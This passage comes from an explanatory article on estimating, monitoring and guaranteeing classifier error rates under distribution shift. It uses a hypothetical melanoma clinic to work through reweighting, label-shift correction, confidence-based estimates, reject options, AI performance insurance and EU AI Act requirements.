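In label shift, the class frequencies change, but each class still looks the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives seasonal disease as an example. The invented clinic might take over the patients of a coastal town where melanoma is more common but looks the same as elsewhere.

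Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label. If pathologists adopt a broader definition of melanoma, a lesion that used to count as a mole may now count as a melanoma, even though the photographs haven't changed. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) uses the term domain shift for a change in both the inputs and this relation. A move to another hospital can easily cause domain shift, since it brings different cameras, patients and doctors.

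### Reweighting the measured error rates

Suppose that 30% of the clinic's new photographs fall into group A, 30% into group B and 40% into group C, instead of 60%, 25% and 15%. The clinic has no diagnoses for them yet, but it can apply the error rates it measured earlier to the new shares:

0.30 × 4% + 0.30 × 16% + 0.40 × 40% = 22%.

With 10,000 photographs a year, it should now expect about 2,200 errors instead of 1,240. The new estimate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, up from 0.7, because it depends heavily on the 300 hold-out photographs in group C.

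The 22% is right only if the error rate within each group is unchanged. Because of the grouping loss described earlier, group B can contain dermatoscope images with a 2% error rate and phone images with a 30% error rate. If all the new photographs in group B come from phones, the overall error rate is 26.2%, and the difference cannot be detected from the confidence values.

Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual inputs. Each hold-out photograph x gets the weight

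w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

which is the factor by which such photographs have become more common. The estimated error rate is the weighted number of errors divided by the number of photographs. In the example, the weights are 0.5 for group A, 1.2 for B and 2.67 for C, and (48 × 0.5 + 80 × 1.2 + 120 × 2.67)/2,000 is again 22%.

Nobody knows how probable a whole photograph is, so users often train a second model to tell old photographs from new ones. If it trains on equally many of each and gives a photograph a 0.8 probability of being new, that photograph's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weights can reflect the type of camera and any other differences the second model detects.

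This method assumes covariate shift and requires that every kind of new input also occurs among the old ones, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the clinic buys a camera it has never used, its hold-out set may contain no comparable photographs to weight. With only a few comparable cases, the estimate can be very imprecise. If half of the new photographs resemble only 20 old ones, and the classifier got 8 of those wrong, those 20 alone contribute a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

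### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, only the share of cases in each class changes, and the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before. To keep the arithmetic short, we merge all classes except melanoma into one. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of other lesions. If 10% of lesions are melanomas, it flags 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5% of all photographs, and its error rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%.

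Now it starts flagging 27.5% of photographs. If m is the new share of melanomas, then

0.80m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.275,

so m is 30%. The new error rate is 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 5% = 9.5%. With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class, and the clinic can solve them together as long as the classes don't produce indistinguishable patterns of predictions.

Another method, expectation–maximisation, uses the class probabilities instead of the predicted classes. It starts from a guess at the new class frequencies, adjusts every photograph's class probabilities to match, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. When the share of melanomas rises from 10% to 30%, the method raises a photograph's melanoma probability from 0.20 to 0.49. It needs class probabilities that were well calibrated on the old data.

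Both methods assume that each class looks the same as before, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states as p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y). A new camera can make this assumption false. Suppose the share of melanomas stays at 10%, but the camera's colours cause the classifier to flag 15% of harmless lesions instead of 5%. It then flags 21.5% of photographs. Because the equation still uses 5%, it overestimates the share of melanomas at 22% and gives an error rate of 8.3%. The true error rate is 15.5%.

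The damage can go beyond the error estimate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, cites work showing that a change in disease frequency also affects recalibration and the rule that turns class probabilities into a decision. A clinic that wrongly infers a rise in melanomas might therefore lower its threshold for flagging them and cause more false alarms.

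### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a simpler method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). The user chooses a threshold so that the share of hold-out inputs with confidence below it equals the classifier's error rate on the hold-out set. The estimated error rate on new inputs is the share of them with confidence below the same threshold.

Suppose ten hold-out photographs have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55, and the classifier is wrong on those with 0.90, 0.62 and 0.55. Its error rate is 30%, so the threshold must lie between 0.74 and 0.81, say at 0.78. Ten new photographs have confidences of 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.49. Five of these confidences are below 0.78, so the estimated error rate is 50%.

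Other methods give different estimates for the same ten photographs. The classifier's average confidence on them is 0.768, which implies an error rate of 23%. The difference-of-confidences method adds the drop in average confidence, here 6.4 points, to the old error rate of 30%, which gives 36%.

To see what ATC assumes, we can write the true error rate as

share below the threshold + share wrong above it − share right below it.

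ATC keeps only the first term, so it is exact when the other two cancel. They cancel in the hold-out set, where the error at 0.90 offsets the correct prediction at 0.74, but they may not cancel on new inputs. For the clinic, if 12.4% of the old photographs fall below the threshold, so do 83% of those in group C (breaking ties at random). When group C grows to 40% of photographs, ATC estimates an error rate of 33%. The correct rate is still 22% if the error rates within the groups are unchanged.

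Despite this, ATC worked well on many real datasets. Garg and colleagues tested it on new ImageNet photographs collected in a similar way to the originals. The version that uses entropy instead of confidence was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for the average confidence after temperature scaling. This version did much worse when the new images showed subtypes of the classes that were missing from the training data. On four datasets of this kind, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, while the average confidence was off by 22 to 30 points.

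They also study a simple two-class model where the classifier relies partly on a genuine feature and partly on a shortcut, such as a ruler that often appears next to melanomas. They prove that ATC stays accurate in this model if only the shortcut becomes less reliable. If the genuine feature also becomes less pronounced, ATC can underestimate the error rate.

### Disagreement between models

One can also train the same network twice from different random starting points and estimate the error rate as the share of new inputs on which the two versions disagree. This assumes that the two versions disagree as often as the classifier is wrong, so it misses the errors they share. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this estimate was off by 6.2 points on the new ImageNet photographs and by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, where even an estimate based on average confidence was off by only 2.4 points.

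Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to get an upper bound on the classifier's error. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The critic is a linear model that takes the classifier's internal features or logits as input. If even the best critic can't disagree much on the new inputs while agreeing on the old ones, this is evidence that the classifier still works.

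The argument treats the true labels as if they came from another model. The classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with that model, so

new error rate = old error rate + (disagreement with the true labels on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs).

The clinic can't compute the bracket because it has no new labels, but it can compute the same difference for the critic, which we write as Δ. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the difference for the true labels is no larger than Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new error rate is then at most

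old error rate + Δ + √[(n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ)/(2 n_old n_new)],

where the last term allows for chance variation in the two samples. Suppose the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of 2,000 old photographs and 14% of 2,000 new ones, none of them used to train it. With δ = 5%, the bound is 12.4% + 11% + 6.1% = 29.5%.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with other methods on 11 image datasets. The table excludes networks with domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's representations of old and new inputs similar.

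| Method | Average distance from the true error rate | Estimate not too low | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% of cases | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 12.2 points |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points |
| Bound, using logits | 15.0 points | 99% | 0.1 points |
| Bound without the last term | 8.3 points | 76% | 7.2 points |

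ATC's estimates were the closest on average, but they were too low in 70% of cases. A clinic that wants to avoid underestimating its error rate would do better with the full bound, even though the bound was 15 points off on average. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the older methods underestimated the error rate by more as the true rate rose.

For networks with domain-adversarial training, the bound was high enough in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this problem. The training removes differences between old and new inputs from the features, so a critic that uses those features can't disagree much with the classifier, whether or not the classifier is making more mistakes.

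*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identified a further weakness by proving that, with more than two classes, minimizing the loss used to train the critic may not maximize disagreement, even with unlimited data. The loss compares the critic's logit for the classifier's predicted class with the average of its other logits, but the critic disagrees whenever any one of those other logits is higher. For example, if the critic's logit is 2 for the predicted class and its other logits are 3 and −5, it already disagrees, but the loss remains large because the other logits average only −1.

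They replaced it with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's predicted class. In 130 combinations of dataset and model, the new loss found the greatest disagreement almost 80% of the time. This is an improvement because a critic that misses some of the possible disagreement makes the bound look tighter than it should. However, with either loss, the true error rate exceeded the bound more often than the guarantee allows when δ was small. This may be partly because some of the tested networks had domain-adversarial training.

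### Why every method needs an assumption

The melanoma example shows how two situations can produce the same unlabelled data but different error rates. The classifier now flags 27.5% of photographs instead of 12.5%. If the cause is label shift, the error rate is 9.5%, as we calculated. If the cause is covariate shift, and the error rates among flagged and unflagged photographs have not changed, we can reweight those rates. They were 36% and 2.3%, so the overall error rate is now 0.275 × 36% + 0.725 × 2.3% = 11.6%.

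Collecting more photographs without diagnoses won't show which figure is right. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the inputs come from two overlapping normal distributions. They show that the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every classifier, so a method that is right under one assumption must be wrong under the other.

They also prove a more general result. Even if we know everything about the old inputs and labels and everything about the new inputs except their labels, we can work out the error rate of any given classifier only if our assumptions leave a single possibility for how the new labels depend on the inputs. For example, suppose two possibilities remain, and 30% of photographs of some kind show melanomas under one and 60% under the other. A classifier that calls all these photographs melanomas is wrong on 70% of them in the first case and 40% in the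 second.

Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which only the labels change, at random. Suppose this happened to 10% of the labels in a three-class version of the clinic, with each changed label equally likely to become either of the other two classes. The error rate would rise from 12.4% to 20.5%, but every confidence value, group share and disagreement rate would stay the same.

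*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a monitoring tool that estimates performance from recalibrated confidence and works relatively well when class frequencies change. Its developers warn that it can't ensure safety under arbitrary shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends first stating the assumed relation between old and new data. If there is no good reason to assume one, the user needs labels from the new source.

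### A confidence threshold on new eye photographs

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) tests what happens when a confidence threshold chosen at some hospitals is applied at others. The researchers trained three networks on photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh to sort images of the retina into nine classes, such as glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy and healthy. They averaged the networks' class probabilities and used separate validation images to choose a threshold at which 95% of accepted predictions should be right.

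They then applied the same threshold to a test set from the Bangladeshi hospitals and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

| Images | Number | Accuracy on all images | Acceptance rate | Accuracy among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test set | 656 | 0.909 | 88% | 0.947 |
| JSIEC | 260 | 0.773 | 67% | 0.850 |
| RFMiD | 1,300 | 0.575 | 59% | 0.665 |

On the internal images, the threshold almost met its target of a 5% error rate among accepted predictions. On RFMiD, about a third of the accepted predictions were wrong, nearly seven times the target. These differences are too large to be chance, because the standard error is under 3 percentage points even for JSIEC, where the classifier accepted only about 174 images.

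Many more of the new images fell below the confidence threshold, and confidence still separated right from wrong answers to some extent. The figures for RFMiD imply that about 55% of the rejected predictions were wrong, compared with 33.5% of the accepted ones. But errors rose much faster than rejections, so a user who watched only the acceptance rate would have noticed a change without learning how much the errors had increased.

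Part of the drop on the outside collections comes from how Sourav and colleagues counted errors. Both collections contain only seven of the classifier's nine classes, and the figures in the table appear to count a prediction of either missing class as an error. When they limited the classifier to the seven shared classes, its accuracy on all RFMiD images rose from 0.575 to 0.684, still far below the 0.937 it reached for the same classes on internal images.

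Sourav and colleagues tried several versions of label-shift correction, including the two described above, but none solved the problem. Although one network's accuracy on RFMiD rose by 8.5 points, the corrections generally made the combined classifier less accurate. In REFUGE, another outside collection, the combined classifier correctly recognised only 24% of the eyes without glaucoma, compared with 94% of healthy eyes in the internal test. The networks evidently responded differently to healthy eyes in the new photographs. That violates the assumption behind the correction, as the new camera did in the melanoma example, and probably explains why the corrections generally failed.

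The average confidence may have been a better guide here than the threshold. The combined classifier had an expected calibration error of 4.6 points on RFMiD, presumably for the shared classes, and the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy can't be larger than that. On JSIEC, where accuracy had fallen less, the calibration error was 7.2 points. Without labels from the new hospitals, nobody could have known how far to trust the average confidence.

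### Checking with fresh labels

A clinic can check whether its error rate has risen by counting the errors again in a random sample of new photographs. The number of labels it needs depends on how large a rise it wants to detect. The table gives approximate numbers for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, starting from an error rate of 12.4%.

| New error rate | Labels needed if the old rate is known exactly | Labels needed if the old rate comes from 2,000 cases |
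|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 6,900 | No number is enough |
| 15.0% | 1,050 | 2,400 |
| 17.4% | 300 | 360 |
| 22.0% | 90 | 90 |

Detecting a large rise in the error rate takes few fresh labels. With 90, the clinic would expect 11 errors at the old rate and 20 at a rate of 22%, and it should investigate if it counts 17 or more. The clinic cannot detect a rise of one percentage point, because the uncertainty in the old rate is nearly as large as the rise. If the clinic only needs to know whether the current rate is acceptable, it can skip the comparison and compute a binomial upper bound from the fresh labels.

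How often the clinic should check depends on how many extra errors it can tolerate before noticing a rise in the error rate. It handles about 190 photographs a week, so a rise from 12.4% to 22% causes about 18 extra errors a week. To detect that rise before it causes 100 extra errors, the clinic needs a batch of 90 labels about every five weeks. It should check more often if biopsy results take weeks to arrive, since the errors continue while it waits.

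Repeated checks also produce false alarms. With 12 checks a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year with no real change is 46%. The clinic can keep the yearly chance at about 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but it then needs about 160 labels per check instead of 90. Labeling another batch after an alarm, before doing anything drastic, may require fewer labels overall.

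The clinic can use the methods described earlier to reduce the number of labels it needs. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends one of them to covariate shift. The paper also covers measures such as the share of diseased patients that a classifier detects.

Unlabelled photographs can still help the clinic decide when to collect more labels. If the share in group C rises from 15% to 40%, the clinic will see about 77 of them in a week instead of 29, long before any biopsy results arrive. MOVAL's developers recommend manual review or new labels when the estimated performance falls below the acceptable level, when confidence scores disagree strongly, or when the estimated class frequencies differ greatly from those in the validation data.

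Subtler changes take more data to find. In *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual images affected by a change. In one experiment, the only change was the direction a fish faced in photographs. With fewer than 250 images from before the change and 250 from after it, no method did better than chance. Such a change may also be harmless, because a classifier may recognise the fish equally well whichever way it faces.

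The clinic therefore needs to collect some fresh labels regularly, even when its photographs look the same. As in Salako and Muhammad's study, a long run without errors may only reflect easy conditions. If pathologists change their definition of melanoma, the clinic will see the effect only in new diagnoses.

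## Deciding what to accept, review, insure or approve

The clinic can use the error probability for a photograph to decide whether to rely on the classifier's answer or pay a dermatologist to look at the lesion. The right choice also depends on how bad an error would be and how much a review costs.

### When to send an answer for review

Let e be the error probability, c the cost of an error and r the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. Relying on the classifier costs e·c on average and a review costs r, so a review is the cheaper choice when

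e > r/c.

This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. In that paper's version, the answer is used only if the top-class probability is at least 1 − r/c. The total cost is the sum of the costs for each photograph, so making the cheaper choice for each one gives the lowest total.

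If a review costs 1 unit and an error costs 8, the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. The table shows what happens to the clinic's 2,000 photographs when the clinic applies this threshold to different estimates of e.

| Estimate of the error probability | Photographs reviewed | Errors among accepted answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% for every photograph | 0 | 248 | 1,984 |
| Uncorrected confidence | 300 | 128 | 1,324 |
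| Measured rate in each group | 800 | 48 | 1,184 |
| Measured rates, with camera type in group B | 550 | 53 | 974 |

If the clinic uses the uncorrected confidence, it estimates a 10% error probability for group B and accepts those answers. The measured rate is 16%, which is above the threshold, so reviewing group B saves 140 units. Knowing the camera type saves another 210 units, because the clinic can accept the dermatoscope images and review only the phone images. Using the overall error rate gives the worst result. That rate is just below the threshold, so the clinic reviews nothing, even though 40% of the answers in group C are wrong.

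If the clinic relies on the uncorrected confidence, it will also underestimate its costs. It will expect 74 errors among the accepted answers and a total cost of 892, about a third less than the real 1,324.

The decision about group B is less certain than it looks in the table. With 80 errors in 500 photographs, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 13% to 19.5%, so the lower end is barely above the threshold. If an error cost 6 units instead of 8, the threshold would be 16.7% and the clinic should accept group B.

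Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability q, a review costs r + q·c on average, and the threshold rises to r/c + q. With q = 5%, the threshold is 17.5%. Accepting groups A and B then costs 1,444 units, while accepting only group A costs 1,504, so reviewing group B no longer lowers the total cost.

Chow's rule compares the error probability with a fixed threshold, so the probabilities must be calibrated. But a clinic that can review only a fixed number of cases just needs to rank them well by probability of error.

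### When some errors are worse than others

Chow's rule in this form treats all errors alike, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole can be fatal, while mistaking a wart for a mole does little harm. To account for this, the clinic needs the probability of each class and a table with the cost of each kind of mistake. The following costs are invented, and a review still costs 1 unit.

| Classifier's answer | True class: melanoma | True class: mole | True class: wart |
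|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mole | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Wart | 100 | 1 | 0 |

To find the expected loss of an answer, the clinic multiplies the probability of each class by the loss from giving that answer when that class is the true one, then adds the results. It does this for each possible answer and picks the one with the lowest expected loss, or a review if the loss from a review is lower.

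Suppose the classifier is calibrated and gives each of two photographs a probability of 0.90 for mole. The error probability is 10% for both, so the simple rule, with its threshold of 12.5%, would accept both answers. The first photograph has a probability of 0.09 for melanoma and 0.01 for wart, so answering "mole" has an expected cost of 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.01, about nine times the cost of a review. The second has a probability of 0.001 for melanoma and 0.099 for wart, so the same answer has an expected cost of only about 0.20.

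If no reviewer is available, the clinic should treat the first lesion as a melanoma, even though it is probably a mole. The expected loss is then 0.91 × 5 = 4.55, about half the expected loss from answering "mole".

With these costs, a melanoma probability of about 1% is enough to justify a review. The clinic therefore has to know whether its classifier's small melanoma probabilities are right, and checking them takes many labels. Among 2,000 photographs with a melanoma probability of 1%, we expect only 20 melanomas, and the standard error of the observed melanoma rate is 0.22 percentage points.

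Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measure dangerous errors separately. They combined 39,970 photographs of the retina from three public collections and divided them into four grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Patients with the two higher grades need treatment. The critical false negative rate is the share of accepted photographs with these two grades that the classifier assigned to one of the two lower grades.

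They ran a network 30 times on each photograph, drawing its parameters at random from a learned distribution each time. For each class k, they computed

C_k = (variance of the class probability)/(2 × its mean).

Dividing by the mean gives more weight to disagreement about low-probability classes. If the probability of the highest grade averages 0.06 over the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06, its C_k is 0.03. A class with the same standard deviation but an average of 0.50 has a C_k of 0.0036.

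Toure and Stephens then chose photographs for review by taking those with the highest C_k for either of the two serious grades. When they accepted 80% of the photographs, the critical false negative rate was 30.2%, compared with 43.9% when they chose by top-class probability. Even at the lower rate, the network missed three in ten of the accepted patients who needed treatment, although it classified about 80% of all test photographs correctly.

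Which score was best depended on how Toure and Stephens produced the 30 runs. Averaged over all acceptance rates, this score had a critical false negative rate of 28.5%. Another of their scores, which detects runs where probability moves between a harmless and a serious grade, had a rate of 41.6%. When they produced the runs with Monte Carlo dropout instead, the first score's rate rose to 41.9% and the other's fell to 19.7%. A clinic therefore can't assume that a score that worked for another network will work for its own.

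The ten scores compared do not include the average probability of a serious grade, which the cost table uses and which would have been a natural baseline.

The critical false negative rate can also be higher for a score that leads the clinic to miss fewer patients. Suppose one score leaves 100 serious cases among the accepted photographs and the classifier misses 30 of them, while another leaves 50 and the classifier misses 20. The second score has the higher rate, 40% instead of 30%, but the clinic misses ten fewer patients. The clinic should therefore also count the missed cases as a share of all serious cases.

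### Guarantees for the accepted answers

Some users start with a limit on the error rate among accepted answers instead of a table of costs. They could choose a threshold from the curve of error against acceptance rate described earlier, but a threshold picked because it did well on the hold-out set may do worse on new inputs.

Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a binomial bound to allow for sampling error in the error rate measured on a hold-out set. The user chooses a target error rate and a permitted chance δ that the true error rate exceeds it. The procedure then searches for a confidence threshold, halving the range of candidates at each step. For each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the accepted hold-out cases and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. With m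 hold-out cases, the search takes at most about log₂ m steps, so the procedure allows each bound a failure chance of δ divided by that number.

Suppose the clinic wants at most 8% errors among accepted answers, with δ = 5%. With 2,000 photographs there are 11 steps, so each bound may fail with a probability of 0.45%. Groups A and B together have 128 errors in 1,700 photographs. That rate, 7.5%, is below the target, but its upper bound is 9.4%. The bound for group A alone is 5.7%, so the clinic should accept only group A.

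The procedure works with any number of classes because it uses only whether each answer is right. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while accepting almost 60% of the test images. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five most probable classes, which is much easier than ranking the true class first.

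Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues get their guarantee from conformal prediction, but only for two classes. A conformal set can then contain no class, one class or both, and the user accepts only the sets with exactly one. An empty set always misses the true class, and a set with both classes never does. If ε is the chosen miss rate, then

ε = P(empty) + P(wrong | one class) · P(one class),

and therefore

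P(wrong | one class) = [ε − P(empty)]/P(one class).

The user can estimate the right-hand side without labels for the new inputs. Suppose a classifier has two classes, melanomas and other lesions, and ε is 5%. If 100 of 10,000 sets are empty and 8,000 contain one class, the estimated error rate among the accepted answers is (500 − 100)/8,000 = 5%.

With three or more classes, the first equation is no longer complete, because sets with several classes can also miss the true class. For example, the set {mole, wart} misses a melanoma. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest building a separate model to distinguish each class from all the others. The user then has several guarantees instead of one, and two models may assign the same photograph to different classes.

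A simpler extension, which is not in the paper, works for any number of classes. Misses by the larger sets can only reduce the number left for the one-class sets, so [ε − P(empty)]/P(one class) is still an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers. This limit may be much higher than the real rate.

The equation holds exactly if the conformal sets miss the true class at exactly the rate ε. When the calibration set is fixed, as it usually is in practice, the real miss rate can be higher. To keep it below ε with probability 1 − δ, the user runs the method at a stricter rate,

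ε̃ = ε − √[ln(1/δ)/(2h)],

where h is the number of calibration cases. For ε = 5%, δ = 5% and h = 2,000, ε̃ is 2.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues then put ε̃ into the formula for the error rate among accepted answers. By their own argument it should be ε, because only ε limits the real miss rate. If there are no empty sets and 80% of sets contain one class, their formula gives a limit of 2.8%, but the argument supports only 6.3%.

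Users also can't always get the acceptance rate they want. In one of the paper's experiments, on a small chemical dataset, the method never produced one-class sets for more than about 40% of inputs. A clinic that already has labelled photographs can avoid most of these complications by using the binomial procedure.

A guarantee's formula is also worth checking, because it may limit a different probability from the one described in words. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) looks for a region of inputs that a two-class classifier can treat as safe. Its formula limits the probability that an input is both inside the region and unsafe, but the text describes this as the probability that an input is unsafe given that it is inside. If the limit is 5% and the region contains 20% of all inputs, the formula allows up to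 a quarter of the accepted inputs to be unsafe.

All these guarantees are averages over the accepted inputs, and they apply only while new inputs resemble the hold-out set. The threshold for the retina classifier described earlier was meant to allow 5% errors, but a third of its accepted answers were wrong on one outside collection.

### From single inputs to a system

A classifier is often part of a larger system, and what matters then is how often the system fails. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, divides a classifier's answers into four groups, according to whether they are right and whether the system rejects them. If the clinic accepts only group A, these four groups make up the following shares of all photographs.

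| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 57.6% | 2.4% | 60% |
| Sent for review | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Total | 87.6% | 12.4% | 100% |

Rejection sends about four-fifths of the errors to review, but three of every four reviewed answers are correct. The relevant error rate for the system is the 2.4% of all photographs that lead to an undetected error, not the 4% of accepted answers that are wrong.

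To get a failure rate per hour, we need to know how often the system uses the classifier and what happens after each answer. Let n be the number of decisions per hour, w the probability that an answer is accepted and wrong, and h the probability that such an error causes an accident. Let φ be the probability of a rejection and f the probability that the response to a rejection causes an accident. The expected number of accidents per hour is then

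n(w·h + φ·f).

A hypothetical car reads 100 traffic signs an hour, with w = 1 in 10,000 and h = 1 in 100, so undetected errors cause one accident per 10,000 hours. If the car also rejects 1% of signs, and 1 in 10,000 rejections leads to an accident, for example through sudden braking, rejections also cause one accident per 10,000 hours. Making the classifier reject more signs might then increase the total number of accidents.

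The value of f depends on the system. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can brake or ask the driver to take over, and a train can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Its designers need another way to keep it safe when the classifier gives no answer.

The formula counts decisions, but a camera may take many frames of one sign. Suppose it takes ten, the classifier misreads each with a probability of 1%, and the system fails only if the classifier misreads all ten. If the errors were independent, the probability of failure would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But if mud covers part of the sign, the classifier may misread every frame. If all the errors come from causes that make it misread every frame of a sign, the system misreads 1% of signs, and taking more frames doesn't help.

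Dependence between errors can make a system less likely to fail. If each frame has a 1% chance of being wrong and one wrong frame is enough to make the system fail, the probability of failure over ten frames is 9.6% when the errors are independent and 1% when the frames are always wrong together. The designer therefore needs to know both how the errors cluster and how the system combines the answers.

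The same problem arises when a system uses several classifiers. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs are both wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, but on up to 10% if they make the same mistakes. Khokhar and colleagues recommend measuring how often all the classifiers are wrong on the same input, which requires only a count on the hold-out set and is much safer than multiplying the separate error rates. They also count how often all the classifiers reject the same input, since the system then has no answer to use.

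### Insuring the error rate

A company that can't reduce its model's error rate further may be able to pay an insurer to cover some of the losses from those errors. Munich Re issued its first policy for an AI model, a fraud detector, in 2018, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. One common arrangement is a performance guarantee. In an example from Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a vendor promises that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re covers the customer's losses if it doesn't.

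The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reported in March 2026 that the insurer Mosaic and Munich Re were offering up to €15 million of such cover. The two companies set a threshold for each model and write it into the policy. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gave the examples of a quality-control system promised to detect 95% of defects and a fraud detector promised to identify 98% of fraudulent transactions. Each promise limits the error rate within one true class, so the parties need some way to find the defects and frauds that the model missed.

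Michael Berger, the head of Munich Re's AI insurance team, said in a 2024 Risk & Insurance interview (*6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*) that a policy can pay for every error or only when an error rate crosses a threshold. Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, describes the product in *Insuring AI*, a presentation to actuaries, as insurance against more errors than expected. This makes sense because a company can include the expected errors in its prices.

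Munich Re says its staff first examine how the client builds, monitors and updates the model. They then use past predictions and outcomes to estimate how likely the model is to underperform, and by how much. Prosiegel adds that the staff look at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The premium depends on the model's quality and on how stable its performance is.

A hypothetical policy for the clinic shows why stability matters. Suppose the clinic classifies 10,000 photographs a year, and the insurer pays €200 for each error above 1,400, an error rate of 14%. If the true rate were exactly 12.4% and errors were independent, the yearly rate would have a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, and a claim would be almost impossible. But the 12.4% is an estimate from 2,000 photographs, with a standard error of 0.74 points. Combining both sources of uncertainty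 gives a standard deviation of 0.81 points and a claim probability of about 2.4%. Most claims would be small, so the expected payout is only about €150 a year.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new camera raises the error rate to 22% for the whole year. The insurer would then pay for 800 errors, or €160,000. A 5% chance of paying that much adds €8,000 to the expected yearly payout. Nearly the whole premium therefore depends on the 5% figure, which the insurer can't estimate from the clinic's hold-out set.

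The claims Berger described came from both sources. In one, a fraud detector happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. In another, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and the client needed a couple of months to restore the model's performance.

Insurers usually rely on losses under different policies being unrelated. That assumption fails if 20 clinics use the same classifier and the same new camera, because all 20 may claim in the same year, for a total of €3.2 million. Munich Re's product page *aiSure™* warns that an AI system repeats its mistakes until someone corrects them. In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, Michael von Gablenz says the company has studied how shared algorithms or training data can make models fail together, and uses this research to set prices and limit its total exposure.

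Von Gablenz also says conformal prediction lets Munich Re put statistical limits on a model's failure probability. On its question page, the company says it can price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time, and it cites the papers by Ghandwani and colleagues and Singh and colleagues, but it gives no formula there. As we saw earlier, the printed version of InvCP gives an average estimate of about 50% or more even for a classifier that never makes a mistake. A premium based on that number would be far too high for a good model, so Munich Re presumably uses something else to set its prices.

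Munich Re sells these policies, and its staff helped write both papers, so its statements about its methods are not independent evidence that they work. But an insurer has a reason to avoid underestimating the error rate, since it pays for the extra errors. A high premium is weaker evidence of a bad model, because it may also reflect a lack of data or competition.

### What regulators and standards ask for

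Laws and standards for classifiers in high-risk uses generally call for the developer to choose suitable measures and limits and to produce evidence that the system meets them. They generally don't set one maximum error rate.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the system's accuracy levels and accuracy measures in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand.

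These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

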